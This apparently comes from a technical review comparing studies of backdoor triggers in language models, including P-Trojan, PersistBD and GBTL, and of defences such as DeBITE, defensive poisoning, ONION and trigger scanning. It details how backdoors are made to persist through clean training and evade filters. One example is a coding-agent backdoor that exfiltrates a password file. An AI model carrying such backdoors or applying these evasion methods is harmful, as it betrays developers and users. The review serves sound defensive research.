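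The comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B is fairer because all three triggers started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. After clean training, P-Trojan's ASR was 99%, while the other two had fallen to 15% and 10%. But two models with an ASR of 100% can differ in how well they have learned a backdoor. One may give the payload a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.999, and clean training has to change the second model more before the backdoor fails. Cui and colleagues don't report the backdoor loss at release or the cosine for the loss-optimised trigger, so we can't tell how much of P-Trojan's advantage comes from alignment.

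Clean training on SST-2 may be close to the best case for P-Trojan, because the search aligned the trigger with the gradient of that task. The researchers call it the worst case for the attacker, since the developer is retraining the task that the attacker poisoned. The ASR also stayed at 100% after fine-tuning on SST-5, but that task is very similar, with five grades of sentiment instead of two. When the researchers poisoned GSM8K instead of SST-2, P-Trojan again kept a 100% ASR through both rounds.

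### Why the persistence ratio can mislead

Cui and colleagues measure survival by a persistence ratio, which is the ASR after clean training divided by the ASR at release. The ratio makes it easy to compare attacks that start at different levels, but it can make weak attacks look effective. An attack that works 5% of the time both before and after clean training has a persistence ratio of 100%.

BadEdit benefits from measuring persistence as a ratio. It inserts the backdoor as a piece of knowledge, using 15 prompts to calculate a small change to the weights of certain layers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its ASR went from 53% to 52% over both rounds of clean training, a persistence of 98%. On LLaMA3.2-1B, it rose from 49% to 55%, which would be 112%, though the published table gives 100%. BadEdit's persistence nearly equals P-Trojan's on these two models, but it succeeds about half as often. Cui and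 colleagues note its low success rate.

BadEdit's stability still suggests that a backdoor can last without an optimised trigger. On the smallest model, though, BadEdit left accuracy on ordinary reviews at only 70% at release, compared with about 90% for the other attacks.

### Replay and frozen weights

P-Trojan's 100% result after training on mathematics and code depends on how the developer trains. To stop a model from forgetting an earlier task, developers sometimes mix examples of that task into the new data (replay). They may also freeze some weights so that training cannot change them. Cui and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For replay, they added 2,000 clean SST-2 examples to the second round.

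| Second round of training | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Code accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No replay | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| Replay | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

Without replay, the ASR fell to 67%, which is still high for a backdoor after two rounds of clean training. The drop fits the theory of gradient alignment, since replay supplies the gradient that the trigger was chosen to match, and training on mathematics and code does not. It also fits a simpler explanation, that anything preserving the model's skill at SST-2 also preserves the backdoor. However, replay did not protect the other triggers on the same model, where the fixed trigger stayed at 0% and the loss-optimised one reached only 17%.

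The 99% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, would be better evidence that triggers survive across tasks if it was achieved without replay, but the paper is unclear on this. The appendix mentions replay only for the two larger models, while the note to the main results says that the second round used replay and makes no exception.

The result with frozen weights is less surprising because the model hardly learned the new task, solving only 9.8% of the programming problems. Training that changes a model so little would probably leave a backdoor in place.

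Cui and colleagues say that P-Trojan preserves accuracy on clean inputs. This is roughly true of the two smaller models, but the poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B finished with 41% on mathematics and 87.8% on SST-2, compared with 58.9% and 93.6% for an unpoisoned model. A developer might not suspect a backdoor but could well reject the model for its poor mathematics score.

### An independent test on coding agents

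Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents that fix software bugs. Their trigger, a fixed comment in the code, made the agent send a password file to an attacker. The developer then trained the model for 3,000 updates on successful solutions to other tasks, and afterward used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving tasks.

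Supervised fine-tuning cut the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Reinforcement learning then changed these figures by at most one percentage point.

To explain which backdoors last, Zhan and colleagues measured strength and gradient compatibility. Strength is higher when the backdoor loss at release is lower. Gradient compatibility is g_b · g_c / ‖g_b‖ and, unlike P-Trojan's cosine, uses gradients with respect to the weights. It was negative for all three poisoned models at release, so it predicted the decline that P-Trojan's cosine, which was positive at 0.20, had failed to predict.

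The researchers then varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant. With compatibility close to zero, the ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Greater compatibility generally raised the ASR too. These experiments support the theory behind P-Trojan, but they also show how much the unmeasured strength of Cui and colleagues' backdoors could matter.

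Zhan and colleagues' own attack, PersistBD, keeps the trigger fixed and trains the weights further to increase both factors. Optimising g_b · g_c directly would require second-order gradients, so the attack instead moves the weights a short distance in the direction that strengthens the backdoor and measures the clean loss there. A drop in clean loss means that the same step helps both tasks. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PersistBD raised the ASR after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, but on the largest model the ASR reached only 37%.

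They also adapted P-Trojan to this setting and combined it with their own method. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Ordinary poisoned weights | Weights refined with PersistBD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed comment | 40 | 80 |
| P-Trojan trigger | 52 | 100 |

P-Trojan's trigger added 12 points with ordinary weights, but with 100 test prompts that could be chance. The 20-point gain with refined weights is more convincing, so the learned trigger probably helps. But refining the weights helped more, and both of the trigger's gains are much smaller than the gap Cui and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100% against 0%. The tasks, payload and amount of clean training were different, and P-Trojan's inventors might have adapted it better.

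In this comparison, the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's, which may have made the developer's gradient easier to match. On fully separate data, the fixed comment kept 20% instead of 40%, but Zhan and colleagues did not test P-Trojan under that condition.

More clean training could also change the outcome. When the developer trained for another 3,100 updates on the same examples, the fixed comment's attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Training on new examples then reduced it to 2%. The variety of clean data may therefore matter more than the number of updates, although the new examples were also unsuccessful attempts, unlike the earlier ones.

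PersistBD requires control of the weights, so it is useless to an attacker who only contributes data. In principle, such an attacker could still find an aligned trigger on a surrogate model. But in Cui and colleagues' experiments, the attacker trains and publishes the model and poisons 40% of the data, so the results don't show whether an aligned trigger would last if someone else trained the model with 1% of the data poisoned.

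### Hand-designed triggers that last

Some hand-designed triggers also survive later training. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger survived a full post-training pipeline, and in Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, a constant trigger survived safety training about as well as generated triggers did.

Longer triggers seem more likely to survive later safety training. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023) used long sentences at the start and end of a harmful request, and its attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 80% after renewed safety training. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), short triggers were nearly useless after the first round. The proposed reason is that a request with a short trigger looks much like the plain request inside the model, so training it to refuse one also teaches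 it to refuse the other, whereas a long trigger dominates the model's internal response and makes the two more distinct. But when Zhang, Sun and colleagues re-tested the long trigger on Llama-3.1-8B in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), a defence reduced its ASR from 97.1% to 14.4%.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor instruction that makes a model reveal the data a developer later fine-tunes it on. The instruction still worked after ten passes through that data, which the paper attributes to its being very different from anything in the data. This is closer to the trigger whose product is zero in the two-weight example, because clean training neither strengthens the backdoor nor weakens it much. The evidence is a little indirect because the paper measures how much of the fine-tuning data the model reproduces, which also depends on how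 much the model has memorised, and that grows with every pass.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), fine-tuning designed to displace unknown backdoors erased about 56% of them, but only about 36% when the attacker had planted up to four together.

Cui and colleagues compared P-Trojan with a fixed string of rare tokens, but a person could choose a more durable trigger. A long sentence or an unusual instruction would be a harder test, and a person could write either without a gradient search.

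## Whether defenders can detect or remove learned triggers

P-Trojan's search looks for a trigger that will survive if a developer trains the model again on clean data. Developers can also check the data before training, search the finished model for a trigger, or filter the text that reaches it. GBTL and most other searches optimise only for the payload, so there is no general reason to expect their triggers to get past these defences.

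### Counting words before training

Gupta and colleagues propose a defence called DeBITE, which uses the z-score from their BITE attack to measure how strongly a word is associated with a label. It calculates the score for every word and label, then deletes from the training set all words that score above 3 for any label. This presumably removes many words that aren't triggers, such as "dull", but clean accuracy on SST-2 fell by only about one point.

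DeBITE should easily catch a learned trigger that is the same in every poisoned example. If half of all reviews are positive, and a word appears in f reviews that all have the label "positive", the formula reduces to

z = 0.5 / √(0.25 / f) = √f.

If GBTL's 40 poisoned examples all carry the target label, the trigger's score is about 6.3, and even ten such examples would exceed the threshold of 3. Optimisation affects which word the attacker repeats, but the score depends only on how often that word appears with each label. An attacker who knew about the defence could get below the threshold by also adding the word to 18 negative reviews, but those would teach the model to associate the word with the negative label.

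The calculation assumes that honest reviews rarely contain the trigger word, whereas "but", the trigger GBTL found for Flan-T5, is common in them. If 600 honest reviews contain "but", half of them positive, and the attacker appends it to 40 more with the label "positive", the score is only 1.6 and DeBITE would miss the trigger. A developer could catch it by counting final words separately, since few honest reviews end in "but".

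Gupta and colleagues tested DeBITE on BITE, which chooses its trigger words by optimisation, and on two hand-designed attacks, but not on a single repeated word. They poisoned 5% of SST-2 and used BERT as the victim model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. BKI deletes training examples that contain words with a large effect on the model's predictions, and CUBE deletes examples whose internal representations are outliers.

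| Defence | Bible style | Sentence structure | BITE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.5 | 49.9 | 66.2 |
| BKI | 27.8 | 48.4 | 65.3 |
| CUBE | 31.5 | 49.9 | 66.2 |
| DeBITE | 27.9 | 33.9 | 56.7 |

DeBITE was the best of these defenses against BITE, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. BITE spreads its trigger over many words, so some of them can stay below the threshold and still add up to a strong signal. A person could also choose a long list of words, so BITE's resistance may come from the length of the list rather than the search. None of the attacks was adapted to DeBITE.

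CUBE had no effect, probably because every poisoned example in this test had a correct label. Gupta and colleagues note that CUBE does detect mislabelled poison. That ability would help against GBTL only if GBTL changes labels. Qiang and colleagues say it leaves labels unchanged, although some of their published samples pair the trigger with a changed answer.

A chatbot's training answers are free text, so a developer can't count how often each word appears with each label. The developer can still count repeated strings, which would make Kong and colleagues' learned trigger easy to find because it appeared in 50 of 500 examples. AdvBDGen's trained generator avoids this repetition, so its triggers are harder to find by counting than a single learned trigger.

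### Inoculation prompting

Filtering is a poor option if most of the data has unwanted content. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studied datasets in which nearly every answer combines a useful trait with a harmful one, such as clear conditional guidance with dangerous medical advice. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to each training example that asks for the harmful trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. The model can learn to associate the trait with the instruction instead of learning it as normal behaviour. The developer has in effect created a backdoor with a known trigger, the instruction.

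The trait still appears under other prompts. To reduce this, Dymkiewicz and colleagues developed stratified inoculation prompting, which needs a small set of examples known to be free of the trait. In the main experiments, this set was 5% of the data, and they repeated it until it filled 25% of the training positions. They paired these clean examples with varied prompts. Some were neutral or irrelevant, and others asked for the opposite of the trait or rejected the inoculation instruction. The remaining examples kept that instruction.

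The tests covered six pairs of traits on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. When prompts didn't ask for dangerous medical advice, the average score for such advice was 72.9 out of 100 with ordinary inoculation, 29.7 with the stratified version, and 19.7 with training on clean answers alone. The stratified version leaked less than ordinary inoculation for all six pairs. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts also helped, but less.

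The original instruction still works as a trigger. When the unwanted trait was writing in capital letters, the model scored 90.6 out of 100 for capitals with the instruction present. Replacing some of the unwanted answers under the instruction with clean ones weakened the trait roughly in proportion to the share replaced. The researchers also tied the trait to a password, which a company could strip from users' requests before they reach the model.

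This probably would not stop a poisoning attack. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not test triggers planted by an attacker, whether learned or hand-designed, and did not search for prompts that would bring the trait back. A developer would also have to know the payload to write the instruction. If the instruction accompanied thousands of examples and only 1% of them contained the payload, the attacker's trigger would still predict the payload much better than the instruction did.

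Mistakes in choosing the clean set could also help the attacker. Putting examples with the unwanted trait into the clean set raised leakage substantially, while the opposite mistake had little effect. In the main set-up, a poisoned example that passed as clean would appear five times in training instead of once.

### Planting triggers of one's own

A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger or payload can add harmless backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove the attacker's backdoor as well. Kim and Lee (2026) call this defensive poisoning in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. They add each of four short trigger strings to 1% of the training examples and pair each string with a fixed sequence of random words. Training on this mixture should make the model handle the attacker's trigger and the defensive ones similarly.

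The second stage trains the model on 128 clean examples that a person can check, with and without the defensive triggers. It minimises

L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) ),

where x is a clean instruction, y is its proper answer, x_d is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and y_d is the random words. CE is the ordinary training loss, π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and λ is 0.1. The second term rewards the model for preferring the proper answer even when the trigger is present.

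Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of a 52,000-instruction dataset, using four kinds of trigger. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, on Llama2-7B when the payload was a rude answer. Fine-mixing replaces half of the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model, then trains the resulting model on clean data.

| Defence | "cf" | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | GPT-4o paraphrase |
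| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.5 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 128 clean examples | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 1.8 |
| Fine-mixing | 10.1 | 80.3 | 41.3 | 0.5 |
| Defensive poisoning | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The attack success rate after defensive poisoning never exceeded 3.7% across four models, four triggers and two payloads. On Qwen3-8B, the defended models answered 77 to 89% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data, although the attack itself caused part of this drop.

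The defence's effect depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. With four triggers on Qwen3-1.7B, the ASR for rude answers was close to zero for all four attacks. With six, it was 78.9% for "cf", compared with only 7.3% on the same model with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that too many defensive triggers teach the model to respond specially to anything odd. This is a serious risk, because a developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't check whether the defence has strengthened it.

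The evidence for the merging is mixed. After the first stage, the attacker's triggers and the defensive ones shifted the model's internal state in partly the same directions, far more than expected by chance. But with "cf" replaced by another meaningless string that had no backdoor, the overlap was slightly larger for rude answers, at 0.47 against 0.43. Some of the overlap may therefore be the model's reaction to any strange string. For the sentence-structure and paraphrase attacks, the defensive triggers overlapped more than harmless rewriting did.

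None of the triggers came from a gradient search, and none of the attackers knew about the defence. A learned string of odd tokens resembles the defensive triggers, so it might well merge with them. The defence did work against an ordinary phrase, "As my personal assistant", cutting the attack success rate for rude answers from 83.5% to zero. P-Trojan would be a harder test, because it looks for a trigger that clean training will strengthen, and one of the two terms in the defence's loss is ordinary training on clean examples.

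### Training the poisoned model on clean data

Qiang and colleagues tested three defences against GBTL, using 60 poisoned examples instead of the 40 in their main experiment. One defence trains the model further on clean examples. The other two are applied when the model is used. ONION deletes suspicious words from the input, and in-context learning puts two clean, correctly answered examples before the input. The table gives percentage accuracy on positive and negative SST-2 reviews that contain the trigger. A successful attack makes accuracy on the negative reviews low.

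| Model | No defence | Further clean training | ONION | Two clean examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7b | 100 / 10.9 | 86.1 / 98.0 | 52.3 / 49.4 | 100 / 42.1 |
| LLaMA2-13b | 100 / 0.9 | 96.3 / 95.7 | 94.0 / 93.0 | 98.8 / 92.1 |
| Flan-T5-3b | 95.0 / 6.1 | 93.9 / 97.6 | 92.2 / 50.0 | 91.1 / 7.1 |
| Flan-T5-11b | 88.3 / 2.1 | 90.6 / 98.0 | 91.3 / 51.0 | 82.1 / 6.3 |

For Massive, the requests to a voice assistant, the paper gives overall accuracy and leaves out the test with two clean examples.

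| Model | Clean model | No defence | Further clean training | ONION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7b | 91.8 | 16.5 | 70.6 | 92.2 |
| LLaMA2-13b | 93.0 | 7.5 | 76.6 | 92.0 |
| Flan-T5-3b | 91.0 | 16.5 | 68.4 | 85.0 |
| Flan-T5-11b | 91.6 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 87.4 |

Clean training removed the backdoor almost completely on SST-2, although LLaMA2-7b became worse at recognising positive reviews. On Massive, accuracy was still 16 to 23 points lower than the clean model's. Qiang and colleagues write that the models returned to levels comparable to clean ones, which is fair for SST-2 but not for Massive.

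These results look much better for defenders than Kim and Lee's, where fine-tuning on clean data hardly weakened three of the four attacks on Llama2-7B. The amount of poison may explain the difference, since Kim and Lee's attacker controlled about 10,000 examples. Qiang and colleagues tested the defences only on their own trigger, so we can't tell whether "cf" would have been easier or harder to remove.

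A trigger search can change the outcome if it is designed around this defence, as P-Trojan's is. AdvBDGen's triggers, which come from a search without that design, did no better than constant triggers against latent adversarial training.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A company that downloads a model may have no training data to inspect. Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a benchmark for this situation, with a few hundred backdoored models, in a post on the forum LessWrong. The defender has the model's weights and knows which payload to look for, but has to find the trigger.

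They argue that a defender who doesn't know the payload has little chance of detecting a trigger, because many harmless signals work the same way. For example, a short request to answer in Spanish changes everything the model writes, so a scan for unusual changes in behaviour would flag it along with any real backdoor.

The simplest scan attaches candidate strings to harmful requests, one at a time, and records how often the model complies. Hughes and colleagues tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the planted triggers had success rates in the high nineties, so the scan would flag them. But many other tokens also worked, because the poisoning had weakened the models' refusals in general. On Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The scan can therefore show that a model is unsafe but may not identify the planted trigger.

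The researchers then tried to reconstruct the trigger with greedy coordinate gradient, the search method that GBTL adapts. It found strings that made the models comply, but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes in the models' internal refusal signal did no better. A third method used second-order gradients to measure how far each token disconnects the refusal signal from the weights that normally produce it. This method recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

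These tests used hand-chosen triggers, including a short word and a politician's name. A learned trigger might be easier for a defender to find with gradients, because the attacker chose it to lower the payload's loss on a clean model, and the defender searches for strings that do the same on the poisoned model. An arbitrary word doesn't help the search in this way, because it had no connection to the payload before the poisoning.

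A learned trigger could also be harder to recognise as planted. The second-order scan looks for tokens that disturb refusal more sharply than an ordinary jailbreak, which is a string that gets a model to comply without any poisoning. A trigger found by lowering the payload's loss on a clean model is already a weak jailbreak, so the scan may not distinguish it from an ordinary one. Neither possibility has been tested in this benchmark.

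A trigger's length probably matters more to defenders than how the attacker found it. GBTL's triggers are usually one token, so a defender can try the whole vocabulary on a small batch of inputs, which takes as much computation as an exhaustive search by the attacker. A defender can't find Kong and colleagues' eight-token trigger this way because there are far too many possible combinations of eight tokens to try.

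Hughes and colleagues also trained some models to match a clean model's internal activations on poisoned inputs, in order to evade defences that inspect activations. Their post gives no detection results for these models. They warn that their main backdoors are unrealistically simple, and that a defence that fails on them will probably fail on better ones.

### Removing unlikely words at use

Developers can also filter text by its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. The simplest filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a fixed limit, either before training or when the model is in use. Qiang and colleagues measured perplexity on 100 SST-2 reviews and found that their trigger raised the average only slightly. They conclude that perplexity filters, including ONION, will be ineffective against it.

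This is a reasonable conclusion about filters that score a whole text. Suppose a 20-word review has an average loss of 4 per word, which gives a perplexity of about 55. Adding a surprising word with a loss of 10 raises the perplexity to about 73. Honest reviews could easily differ from one another by more than that, so a limit low enough to catch the trigger would also reject many honest reviews.

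ONION, a defence that Qi and others published in 2020, instead compares each text with shortened versions of itself. It removes one word at a time, recalculates the perplexity with a small language model such as GPT-2, and deletes word i if

p₀ − pᵢ > t,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text, pᵢ is the perplexity without the word, and t is a threshold. In the example, removing the surprising word lowers the perplexity by 18, so ONION would delete it at any threshold below that. A low average perplexity therefore doesn't protect a trigger from ONION.

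The results for GBTL support this. Qiang and colleagues call ONION ineffective on most models, especially for sentiment, but it restored LLaMA2-13b to 94.0% on positive reviews and 93.0% on negative ones. On Massive, it restored every model to between 85.0% and 92.2%, a better result than further clean training achieved. Triggers from the paper's first version, such as "confidentiality", would look out of place at the end of most voice requests.

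A well-hidden trigger probably doesn't explain LLaMA2-7b's poor result on SST-2. Qiang and colleagues used the same trigger for both LLaMA2 models, and ONION deletes the same words whichever model is attacked. If the reviews and threshold were also the same, both models received identical filtered text, and the 13b model's accuracy suggests that the trigger was gone from nearly all of it. The 7b model's scores of 52.3% and 49.4% are close to chance, whereas an active backdoor would have made it answer "positive" almost every time. An error in the test or an unusual sensitivity to missing words seems more likely.

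On the Flan-T5 models, ONION restored accuracy on negative reviews only to about 50%. If the trigger was still "but", a plausible reason is that GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it. "But" is a natural next word after a complete clause, so deleting it may not lower the perplexity. A developer could have the language model score the end of the text as well, since a review that ends with "but" is unusual.

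Hand-designed triggers can also get past ONION. In Kim and Lee's tests of rude answers on Llama2-7B, ONION with a threshold of zero reduced the ASR of "cf" from 83.5% to 29.4%, but the ASR of a fixed sentence only from 96.3% to 80.6%. Removing one word from a fluent sentence usually makes it less fluent, so ONION keeps most of the trigger. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the ASR of the sentence-structure attack even rose with ONION, from 49.9% to 57.0%.

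BITE shows how a search can produce the same kind of resistance by discarding edits to which a language model assigns low probability. ONION lowered BITE's ASR only from 66.2% to 60.3%. GBTL has no such restriction on its search. Neither paper tests a trigger optimised specifically against ONION, although adding perplexity to the search objective would be an obvious step.

ONION also deletes words that aren't part of a trigger, and it lowered clean accuracy by three to four points in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. They also tested STRIP and RAP, which reject inputs while the model is in use, based on how its prediction changes when an input's words are changed. Both lowered accuracy less than ONION did on two of the three attacks, but neither reduced BITE's ASR by more than about three points.

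### Adding clean examples to the prompt

In-context learning adds two clean examples to the prompt, so it needs no extra training and leaves the user's text unchanged. The examples show the model how to do the task properly, which may override the backdoor. They raised LLaMA2-13b's accuracy on negative reviews from 0.9% to 92.1%. LLaMA2-7b improved only to 42.1%, and the Flan-T5 models hardly improved.

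Qiang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The larger LLaMA2 model may be better at learning from examples in its prompt. Flan-T5 differs from LLaMA2 in design and earlier training, and its trigger was probably a different word, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Testing "cf" on LLaMA2-13b would at least have shown whether the clean examples work equally well against a hand-designed trigger.

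A developer can add such examples to every prompt with little effort, but can't easily check whether they help. The accuracy figures above come from reviews that contain the trigger, and a developer who had such reviews could also filter the trigger out.
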